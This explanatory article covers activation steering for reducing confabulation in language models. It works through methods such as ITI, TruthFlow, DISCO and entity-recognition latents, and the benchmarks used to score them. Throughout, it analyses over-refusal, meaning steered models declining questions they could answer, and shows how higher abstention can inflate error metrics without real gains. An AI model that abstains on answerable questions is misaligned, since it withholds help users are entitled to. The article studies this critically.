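# Activation steering to reduce confabulation, and its trade-off with over-refusal

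## Background: made-up answers, steering, and how gains and costs are counted

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to use it to stop models from making up answers to questions they cannot answer. Some of these edits reduce made-up answers, but they often also make the model decline questions it could have answered, so judging an edit requires knowing both effects.

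A confabulation is a fluent, specific answer that a model makes up without the knowledge to support it. The more common term, hallucination, is broader and also covers errors such as a summary that contradicts its source document or a popular misconception that the model learned from its training text.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the chat version of Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The model declined to answer. Then, without changing its weights, they amplified an internal feature that is normally active on names the model recognises, and it made up an answer. The made-up answer is a confabulation. The earlier reply is an abstention, in which a model gives no substantive answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. The experiment caused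 confabulation rather than reducing it, but it suggests why steering looked promising, because whether this model confabulated or abstained depended on an internal feature that experimenters could turn up or down.

### Why models guess, and how often

Some of the guessing comes from how models learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word prediction pushes a model toward false statements even when its training text contains no errors. A model can learn grammar and spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so each one has to be in the training text. They also showed that, in a simplified setting, the rate of made-up answers is at least about as high as the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get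 at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It should rarely make up a country's capital, because capitals appear many times.

That result applies to a model that has only had next-word training. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know", but developers choose and tune models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly every question, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

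A penalty for errors changes when guessing is worthwhile. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, a model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L from a guess. This is above zero only when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% when L = 3. Kalai and colleagues added equivalent scoring rules to the text of the SimpleQA questions and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The same experiment also tested a simple remedy without steering, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so the trade-off between fewer errors and fewer answers also occurs without steering.

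Newer models differ greatly in how much they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model did not get right, the test's "hallucination rate" is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. In the autumn 2026 standings of *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The rate can fall quickly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, which was also slightly more accurate.

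Knowing more and guessing less are separate properties, as a little arithmetic on the same standings brings out. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 questions in 100 wrongly, which is roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate imply something like 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. It knew less and still scored higher. (Not all of these wrong answers need be confabulations in the strict sense, since a model can also hold a false belief. The rate lumps the two together.)

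### What steering does to a model

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the model computes its next token from the vector that leaves the last layer. Write x for the residual stream at one layer and one position. Steering replaces it:

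x_new = x + αd

Here d is the steering vector, a fixed direction in activation space, and α is the steering strength. A larger α shifts the activation further along d, and a negative α shifts it in the opposite direction. The later layers then process the edited activation as usual.

The formula doesn't specify where or when to apply the edit, and papers differ on this more than their similar equations suggest. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, points out that an edit at the last token of the prompt changes the state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. An edit at every new token acts throughout the answer. An edit to earlier prompt tokens can also persist, because the model attends to their stored states when it processes later tokens. The opening words matter a lot for abstention, since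 a model that starts its reply with a name and a date is already committed to an answer.

The direction d has to come from somewhere. The plainest recipe is the difference in means. Collect activations on a set A of inputs, for instance questions that the model cannot answer, and on a contrasting set B, questions that it can. Then

d = (average of x over A) − (average of x over B)

What the two sets have in common cancels out, so d contains only the differences between them, including unintended ones. If the questions in A are about films and those in B are about basketball, d partly represents the topic of film. Well-matched sets and many examples reduce this problem. When A holds true answers and B holds false ones, d is a truthfulness direction. When A holds questions that call for abstention and adding d makes the model abstain more, d is an abstention direction.

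A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as "this answer is wrong", from the activations. The usual form is

P = σ(w·x + b)

The probe multiplies each number in x by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function σ. Its quality is usually given as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weights w also form a direction that can be used for steering. But a good probe shows only that the information is present at that point in the network. Huang treats the claim that changing a feature will change the behaviour as a stronger one that needs its own controls. One of these controls is a push of equal size in a random direction, which tests whether any disturbance would have had the same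 effect.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, offer directions without anyone having to name a property in advance. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to rewrite x as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

The SAE computes the weights a₁, a₂ and so on from x. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises nonzero weights, so only a few entries are active on any one input. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and many latents have an interpretable meaning. For example, one in Gemma 2 is active on names that the model does not recognise. Ferrando and colleagues note that raising the weight of latent j by α is the same as adding αdⱼ to the residual stream. This is the same steering step, with the direction taken from the SAE's dictionary. Picking the right latent out of thousands still requires labelled examples.

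### Correcting an answer and withholding it

An edit can remove a wrong answer by replacing it with the right one or by getting the model to abstain. Correction gives the user the information they wanted, but unlike abstention, it requires the model to already store the fact. The vector d is fixed before the question arrives and is the same for every question, so it cannot contain a particular player's date of birth. At best, it can help the model state a stored fact that it would otherwise have got wrong. Huang makes a similar distinction between search, which can supply missing facts, and edits to internal representations, which change how existing evidence contributes to a prediction. The model has no stored fact to state about Wilson Brown, so abstention is the only good result in that case.

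This gives six possible outcomes for a question.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model can answer** | What the user wants | An error that steering might correct | A false abstention |
| **The model cannot answer** | A lucky guess, if a right answer exists at all | A confabulation, or a false belief | What the user should get |

Sorting questions into the two rows is hard because nobody can directly inspect what a model knows. Ferrando and colleagues counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded everything in between. They acknowledge that a model can guess a fact correctly, or know an entity but miss the facts on the list. Other researchers avoid this problem by writing questions that nobody could answer. This makes the labels more reliable,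 but such questions differ somewhat from those that have an answer the model doesn't know.

### Two error rates, and a coin that seems to help

The two main measures are the false answer rate and the false abstention rate. The first is the share of questions calling for abstention that get a substantive answer anyway. The second is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. Some papers call them "false commitment" and "over-abstention".

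A hypothetical test has 100 questions that a model can answer and 100 about people who do not exist. Without any edit, the model answers 90 of the answerable questions, 80 of them correctly, and 60 of the questions about nonexistent people. The example compares two changes. The first replaces each answer with "I don't know" with probability 1/2. The second is an edit that responds, imperfectly, to whether the model has the knowledge.

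| | No edit | Coin toss | Selective edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct / wrong / abstained | 80 / 10 / 10 | 40 / 5 / 55 | 64 / 6 / 30 |
| Unanswerable: answered / abstained | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 | 5 / 95 |
| Abstentions, all questions | 25% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| False answer rate | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| False abstention rate | 10% | 55% | 30% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 47% | 47% | 15% |

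The coin and the selective edit produce the same number of abstentions, so a higher abstention rate proves nothing by itself. A lower false answer rate is not much better evidence, because the coin halves that rate without using any information about the questions. Either the false abstention rate or the last row distinguishes the coin from the selective edit. The last row shows that the answers remaining after the coin is applied are no more reliable than before.

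Several published measures would improve somewhat under the coin. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained although it knew the answer. On the invented test, the coin lowers this rate from 58% to 22%. It also lowers accuracy from 40% to 20%, which a reader who sees only the hallucination rate will miss. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of the firm's overall index.

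Researchers use "over-refusal" for two different problems. One is false abstention, where a model declines to answer a question it could have answered. In work on safety training, the word usually means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when someone asks how to kill a process on a computer. Ferrando and colleagues use the term "knowledge refusal" when a model cites a lack of information rather than a safety concern. Here, over-refusal means false abstention, and a safety refusal means declining a request because it seems harmful. A model can handle one well and the other badly, and a benchmark for one is a poor measure of the other.

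### What the benchmarks score

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built a test of abstention from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. They sort the reasons for abstaining into six scenarios: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information may be out of date, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, a dog owner gives a prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to use, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. To create more questions with missing context, they took mathematics and science problems from existing benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question. Only some of the six scenarios involve a gap in the model's knowledge, so the benchmark covers much more than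 confabulation about unknown people and things.

The definition of abstention is also broad. It includes saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty, adding caveats, pointing out a flaw in the question or answering only part of it. Searching for stock phrases would miss many of these replies, so Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to judge whether each reply abstained, given the question. Its judgments were correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. That accuracy is high enough to distinguish a model that abstains often from one that hardly ever does, but rather low for measuring a difference of two or three percentage points between steering methods.

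The benchmark uses these verdicts to compute three scores. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, or one minus the false answer rate. Precision is the share of abstentions that were called for, and F1 combines the two. Low precision indicates over-abstention, but the unmodified models scored high on precision, so the paper concentrates on recall.

That choice was sensible for ordinary models, but it suits steering poorly because the edit may be meant to raise abstention. Precision is also a weak indicator of false abstentions. In the invented test, the selective edit triples the false abstention rate, from 10% to 30%, but precision falls only from 80% to 76% because the edit also adds many correct abstentions. The coin even raises F1, from 0.53 to 0.62. Anyone who uses AbstentionBench to judge a steering method should also calculate the false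 abstention rate.

The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the spread between datasets is still useful. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one collection of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Success on questions about invented basketball players therefore doesn't show that a steering method will work on incomplete medical histories.

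Huang states the general point using three quantities. Coverage C is the share of questions that get an answer, selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and joint risk is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Joint risk equals coverage times selective risk, so a method can lower it just by answering fewer questions. The coin lowers joint risk from 35% to 17.5% entirely by reducing coverage.

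Coverage doesn't measure whether an answer contains anything useful. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, grades replies separately for truth and informativeness, and a non-committal reply can count as true. Huang cites a result from DoLa, a method that compares the predictions of different layers and does not use steering. With LLaMA-33B, DoLa raised the share of replies that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, mostly because the model became more willing to answer. Informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, while truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. By subtraction, true but uninformative replies fell from about 31% to 7%, and false replies rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. A method that pushes toward abstention can have the opposite effect, raising truthfulness while making replies much less informative.

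Averages can also hide which questions changed. For interventions in general, Huang proposes comparing answers to the same questions with and without the edit, and reporting both a repair rate and a harm rate. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. An edit that repairs 12 answers and spoils 2 has the same net gain as one that repairs 40 and spoils 30. For steering toward abstention, a right answer that becomes "I don't know" should count toward the harm rate.

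## Steering toward truthful answers

Steering can correct a wrong answer only if the model already stores the right one, and the best-known early method targeted that kind of error. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They found that a probe on the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones much more reliably than the model wrote true answers, with a gap of 40 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the model often stores correct information that it doesn't use in its answers, and they tried to close the gap by editing the activations.

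The real gap is probably smaller than 40 points. The probe sorts finished answers into two groups, so guessing would make it right half the time, while a model writing its own answer has no such advantage. Rejecting a wrong answer can also take less knowledge than producing the right one. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan may still know that it isn't Paris.

### From labelled answers to a vector

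ITI uses examples from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, in 38 categories, that invite common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false reference answers. Li and colleagues used these to make 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

The edit acts on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The procedure has five steps:

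1. Run the model on each question followed by one of its answers, and record the output of every head at the last token.
2. Train a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs, and test it on the rest. Many heads do no better than chance. The best one, in the 14th layer, separates true from false with 83.3% accuracy.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48.
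4. For each of these heads, subtract the average output on false answers from the average output on true ones. This gives a direction θ. Measure the standard deviation σ of the head's output along it.
5. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the head's output at every new token.

With the head outputs written as aₕ, a layer's attention step becomes

x_next = x + Σₕ Qₕ(aₕ + ασₕθₕ)

where Qₕ is the matrix that maps head h's output into the residual stream, and θₕ is zero for every head outside the chosen 48. None of the added terms depends on the question, so within a layer they sum to one fixed vector. ITI is therefore ordinary steering, x + αd, with d assembled from the heads that best separate true answers from false ones. A developer can even store the vector permanently in the model's constant terms, at almost no cost in computation.

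Li and colleagues chose α = 15. Taken literally, this shifts each chosen head's activation by 15 standard deviations, far outside the range of values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs.

### What TruthfulQA's scores count

In TruthfulQA's open-ended format, a judge, usually another language model, rates each answer separately for truth and informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so in principle a gain in truthfulness could come entirely from empty answers. The benchmark's main score, "true × informative", is meant to prevent this by combining the two ratings.

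Papers compute the combined score in two ways. Some multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, and others use the share of answers that are both. Suppose a model replies "I have no comment" to half the questions and states a falsehood for the other half. Half its answers are true and the other half are informative, so the first method gives 25% and the second gives 0%.

Neither version gives credit for a correct abstention. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *TruthFlow*, a later steering paper, that the best reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions is "I have no comment", which the judge still marks as uninformative. An edit that only turned every confabulation into an abstention would make the model more truthful without adding any answers that are both true and informative.

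In the multiple-choice format, researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each reference answer instead of having it write one. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer is the most probable, and MC2 is the share of the probability that falls on true answers. In 2025 the benchmark's developers recommended a simpler version with one true and one false option per question. These scores aren't interchangeable. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 39% on MC1 for an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, while *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports 72% for the same model on the two-option version, where guessing gives 50%. A model that only ranks given answers can't make one up or decline to answer, so a multiple-choice gain is weak evidence that it confabulates less.

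### The 2023 results

Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B and two instruction-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. All figures are percentages, shown without and with ITI. The "informative" column is the combined score divided by the share of true answers.

| | True | True × informative | Informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-7B** | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 97 → 89 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
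| **Alpaca** | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 99 → 98 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| **Vicuna** | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 93 → 84 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

The headline result was Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract describes this as truthfulness, but it is the combined score. Hardly any of Alpaca's gain came from empty answers. By contrast, Vicuna's share of true answers rose by 33 points but its combined score rose by only 22.5, so about a third of the apparent gain disappears when empty answers are not counted. For LLaMA-7B, about a quarter disappears. LLaMA-7B's written answers also improved by 13 points, while its multiple-choice score barely changed.

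The improvement probably depends on the direction of the edit and not only on its size. With the strength tuned separately for each direction, LLaMA-7B's combined score was 42.3% with the difference in means, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 31.2% with a random direction, against 30.5% with no edit. The probe's weights were the best direction for reading truth from a head but a poor one for changing the answer.

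Prompting did better than steering, though. For the LLaMA-7B row, Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions to build the vector. When they put the same questions into the prompt as worked examples, the score reached 49.5%, six points above ITI. Combining the prompt with ITI raised it to 51.4%. The models in the table are very weak by later standards. In Wang and colleagues' tests, with a different judge, two unmodified versions of Mistral 7B scored 70% and 74%.

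### What happens as the strength rises

As Li and colleagues raised the steering strength α, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose and then fell. The model gave more true answers, but it also replied "I have no comment" to more questions. The researchers left the choice of α to the user, with a high value for someone who is extremely cautious about false answers and a lower one for someone who also wants help.

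The choice of which activations to steer changes this trade-off. When Li and colleagues steered individual activations selected from across all the attention heads, 55.3% of answers were true, compared with 45.1% when they steered whole heads. But the combined score for truth and informativeness was lower, at 39.2% compared with 42.3%, which implies that about 71% of answers were informative rather than 94%.

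At high strength, steering can also make a model worse at telling true answers from false ones, so empty answers don't explain all of the damage. Zhan and colleagues applied ITI to 48 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured MC1, a multiple-choice score that doesn't require the model to write an answer. The score rose from 28.5% with no edit to 35.2% at a strength of 10, then fell to 26.1% at 20 and 21.9% at 30.

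At the standard setting, ITI lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MC1 score from 40.2% to 24.5% and its share of true answers in free-form text from 76.1% to 57.5%. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the cause is grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share some of their parts. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B has the same design, and Torop and colleagues used ITI to raise its two-option score from 72.0% to 78.6%. They tuned the number of heads and the strength for each model, so settings carried over from older models may be part of the problem with Qwen.

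The choice of heads matters too. REAL keeps ITI's difference-in-means vectors but ranks the heads with small autoencoders instead of linear probes, and it steers higher-ranked heads more strongly. On the same Qwen model, this raised MC1 to 44.4% and the share of true free-form answers to 80.6%.

### A separate vector for each question

Wang and colleagues object to the idea that one vector can repair every kind of question. For each TruthfulQA question, they computed the difference between the model's activations on a true answer and on a false one. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, many of these differences pointed roughly the same way, but some pointed against the general trend. (They compared the directions in a two-dimensional picture of a single layer, so this illustrates the objection more than it measures it.)

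Their method, TruthFlow, predicts a vector from the question. Let h be the activation at the question's last token, and d the average activation over a true answer minus the average over a false one. During training both are available, and a small network v learns to move from h to d along a straight line:

z_t = t·d + (1 − t)·h, with v(t, z_t) ≈ d − h

A new question has no reference answers, so d is unknown. TruthFlow starts at h, follows v from t = 0 to t = 1, and uses the end point as its prediction of d. It then keeps only the part of the prediction that lies along the 10 to 20 main directions of the training differences, on the assumption that the rest is noise. Finally, it multiplies the result by α and adds it at every token position in one middle layer.

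TruthFlow raised the combined open-ended score, as judged by GPT-4, in all six chat models that Wang and colleagues tested. The gains ranged from 1.3 points for Llama 2 13B to 15 points for Gemma 2 9B, whose score rose from 58.3% to 73.4%. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 48.0% to 61.2%, and its answers were more often true and slightly more informative. Llama 3's MC1 score rose from 32.8% to 41.1%. In the same comparison, ITI lowered the combined score in four of the six models.

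It is less clear whether the improvement comes from making the vectors question-specific. TruthFlow's last step filters the vectors, confining them to a few directions that all the training questions share. Without this step, Llama 3 scored 48.2%, practically the same as with no edit, and Gemma 2 scored 64.7%. Most of the improvement appeared only after Wang and colleagues added the filtering. The natural comparison would be a fixed vector confined to the same directions.

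In *FineSteer*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the differences between preferred and undesired answers into clusters and use the centre of each cluster as a prototype vector. They then mix the prototypes according to the question and add a small learned correction. They report a 7.6% improvement on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.

### Other question sets

If these vectors encoded truth in general, they should also help with questions outside TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues tested them on three other sets and found small gains for LLaMA-7B. Its multiple-choice scores rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a broad exam). On the first two sets, the model only had to rank the true answer above a false one written by GPT-4.

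The result was different when the model answered in its own words. Wang and colleagues trained both methods on TruthfulQA and tested them on Llama 3 8B. The figures are the percentages of answers the judge marked as true.

| | No edit | ITI | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 36.7 | 25.8 | 36.8 |
| Natural Questions | 57.8 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| TriviaQA | 64.0 | 58.6 | 64.9 |

ITI made the answers worse on every set. On HaluEval, a collection of questions paired with plausible wrong answers, it also cut the implied share of informative answers from 92% to 63%. TruthFlow's gains outside TruthfulQA were all below one point. Wang and colleagues describe this transfer as a significant improvement, but a fairer reading is that TruthFlow did no harm on these other sets and helped very little.

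Even the multiple-choice gains may not hold for later models. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) used ITI as a baseline for their own method, which adjusts the probabilities of answer options instead of the activations. On three 7B models, ITI scored about two to three points lower than few-shot prompting on MMLU, and 15 to 22 points lower on a set of mathematics questions.

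### Other places to push

Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, is simpler than ITI. It computes the difference between the mean residual-stream activations for two sets of responses, then adds this vector to the residual stream, usually at one layer. The layer and the vector are the same for every input (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026, *Where to Steer*). Researchers often build the vector from two-choice questions in which only one option shows a given behaviour.

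If the behaviour is hallucination, subtracting the vector should reduce it. Zhan and colleagues tried this at five layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 50 test questions. The model gave the hallucinating option an average probability of 0.504 with no edit, 0.546 after they added the vector and 0.486 after they subtracted it. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the drop of less than two percentage points is tiny, and the test involved no written answers.

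Torop and colleagues moved the edit inside the attention heads. For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. How well a token's query matches the keys of earlier tokens determines how much weight each of them gets, and the head's output is the weighted sum of their values. Adding a vector to every value simply adds that vector to the output. Adding αq to the queries shifts attention between tokens i and j:

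new wᵢ/wⱼ = old wᵢ/wⱼ × exp(α q·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d′)

Here w is the attention weight, k the key and d′ the length of the vectors. Tokens whose keys align with q gain weight, and the others lose it. (Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the weights, because it changes every match by the same amount.) The two edits are called DISCO-Q and DISCO-V, after the query and the value.

Torop and colleagues counted an open-ended answer only if GPT-4o rated it both true and informative. They also reported the two ratings separately, so readers can see whether steering changed how often answers were true, informative, or both. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on 243 test questions.

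| | No edit | ITI | CAA | DISCO-Q | DISCO-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 46.1 | 67.1 | 77.0 | 65.8 | 83.1 |
| True but uninformative | 34.6 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| False | 19.3 | 26.3 | 21.8 | 28.4 | 14.8 |
| Two-option accuracy | 72.0 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 79.0 |

ITI raised the model's combined score by 21 points, but the number of false answers also rose, from about 47 to 64. The score improved because the model gave far fewer empty answers, and some of the questions it had previously not answered now got a false answer. The reverse happened with Vicuna in 2023, although the vectors in both cases pointed from false answers to true ones. The results differed partly because Torop and colleagues tuned every method to maximise the combined score, and answering more questions could raise this model's score far more than being right more often.

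A 21-point improvement of this kind could make things worse for someone who wants fewer confabulations. DISCO-V is the only edit in the table that also reduced false answers, by about 11 out of 243 questions.

The last row shows a separate multiple-choice test, for which Torop and colleagues tuned the edits again. DISCO-Q had the highest accuracy on this test but gave the most false answers in open-ended text. Torop and colleagues suggest that shifting attention helps when the prompt already contains both the right and the wrong answer, which is never the case when a user simply asks a question. On Gemma 2 9B, a combined query and value edit was best on the two-option test, raising accuracy from 83.5% to 87.7%. In open-ended answers, a simpler edit to the input of the attention layers scored 90.5%, compared with 86.4% for the combined edit.

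Gadgil and colleagues keep the vector but choose the layer for each question. On 13 sets of two-choice questions about model behaviour, the best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the question. They measured steerability by subtracting the log-probability of the undesired answer from that of the desired one and taking the slope of this difference as α increases. In the Llama model, always choosing the best layer would have raised CAA's average steerability by 55%, while the trained predictor raised it by about 19%.

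They also tested TruthfulQA and call this test open-ended, but it measures a slope of log-probabilities, so it doesn't show how many written answers were true. With CAA, average steerability rose from 0.715 to 0.830, though the paper gives the same figures for both models, which may be a copying error. The share of questions with a positive slope, which is easier to interpret, rose from 63.8% to 64.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 62.3% to 66.6% in the Qwen model. So even with a layer chosen for each question, adding the truthfulness vector failed to favour the true answer on about a third of the questions.

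### What a truthfulness direction may encode

True answers in TruthfulQA often contradict or deflate the question, while false answers go along with it. Asked which subjects Einstein flunked, an unmodified Llama 3 named French and geography, while the model with TruthFlow replied that he hadn't flunked any. Asked what happens if you rub an old lamp, the unmodified model mentioned a genie, and the model with TruthFlow said "nothing usually happens". Torop and colleagues cite a question about the objectively best razor, where the correct answer is that there isn't one. A vector that separates true from false answers could therefore partly encode denial, a sober tone, or caution.

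No experiment here isolates those ingredients, and there is some evidence for a broader signal. Li and colleagues found improvements in most of TruthfulQA's categories, and no single category accounted for the overall gain. The small multiple-choice gains on trivia and Google queries also suggest a broader signal, since those questions involve few myths. However, ITI lowered the share of true answers in open-ended tests on the same kinds of question. A habit of contradicting the question would help with myths, such as the one about Einstein's school record, but would hurt on plain factual questions, such as who wrote a particular novel.

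Even a direction that encoded truth perfectly would address a different problem from confabulation. A model has usually seen both a popular misconception and its correction in training, and steering can make it more likely to give the correction. When the model is asked about Wilson Brown, the invented basketball player, it has no such correction for steering to favor.

Researchers build these vectors by comparing true and false answers to the same questions, which also removes much of the information that would be useful in his case. Whether the model is familiar with a question's subject depends mostly on the question, so that information is present in both sets of answers and largely cancels out of the difference in means. Comparing questions about familiar names with questions about unfamiliar ones would preserve it.

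## Amplifying the features that mark an unknown entity

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had base Gemma 2 models, which are trained only to predict the next word, complete statements about these entities, such as who directed a given film. They used the completions to assign the "known" and "unknown" labels described earlier. The aim was to find single SAE latents that separate the two groups and to see whether turning one up would make the chat model abstain.

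### Finding a latent for unfamiliar names

They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, which is the first position where the model has read the whole name. For every latent in every layer they computed a separation score:

s = (share of unknown entities on which the latent is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

A latent that is active on 70% of the unknown names and 10% of the known ones would score 0.6. Swapping the two terms gives the score for a latent that marks known entities.

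Some latents separate known from unknown films well but do poorly on songs. To find latents that work across entity types, Ferrando and colleagues computed s for each of the four types and kept the lowest value, so a latent with 0.9 on films and 0.1 on songs scores at most 0.1. The latent with the highest minimum became the unknown-entity latent, and they chose a known-entity latent in the same way. They excluded latents that are active on more than 2% of the tokens in random text, since those respond to much more than names. The best candidates were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rise until about layer 9 and then level off.

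The selected unknown-entity latent activates on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity latent activates on the real names. The invented names share most of their wording with the real ones, so topic alone can't explain the difference.

Ferrando and colleagues found that, on ordinary web text in three models, the correlation between either latent's activity and the probability of the current token was never above 0.07. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the latent responds to any improbable text, and so to obscure names because their next piece is hard to predict.

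They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 76% and 13%. The direction is right, but in the smaller model the unknown-entity latent was silent on almost half of the songs. (Some of these titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for example as the names of older songs.)

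### Turning it up

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base model and then steered the chat model, whose further training included examples of when to decline. They added αd at the last token of the name and at the few formatting tokens that end the user's turn. They used a validation set to choose α, settling on values between 400 and 550. This makes the added vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector it modifies.

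The unmodified Gemma 2 2B abstained on some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-entity latent made it abstain on nearly all of them, for players, films, cities and songs alike. The control edits used ten randomly chosen latents at the same layer and strength. Turning up the known-entity latent slightly reduced abstention.

They also tested the reverse of adding d, which is to stop the model from ever writing along d. For each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part parallel to d:

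W_new = W − W dᵀd

(d has length 1 here.) With the unknown-entity direction gone from every layer and position, the model abstained far less often.

The right steering strength is hard to find. When asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player the model doesn't know, was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At α = 100 it still answered Germany. It abstained at 200, 300 and 400, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 600 it abstained again. From 700 upward, the replies began with stray characters or broke down in other ways. This is only one question, but the effect did not grow consistently with α, and 500 is within the range of strengths that Ferrando and colleagues used.

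The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already abstained on most questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so Ferrando and colleagues added questions about known ones. Amplifying the unknown-entity latent raised abstention in this model too, and any additional abstention on a known entity is false. Amplifying Llama's known-entity latent did not lower abstention.

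In one example of the same problem, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player when the unknown-entity latent was turned up.

Part of the reason may be that the edit interferes with recall. Gemma 2 retrieves facts about a person through attention heads in later layers. These heads read the last token of the name and carry attributes such as a team or a genre to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-entity latent, at a lower strength of 100, the heads attended less to the name even when the entity was known. The drop was significantly larger than with a random latent in 9 of 10 comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all 10 for Llama, but in only 1 of 10 for Gemma 2 9B, though that model's second-best latent did better.

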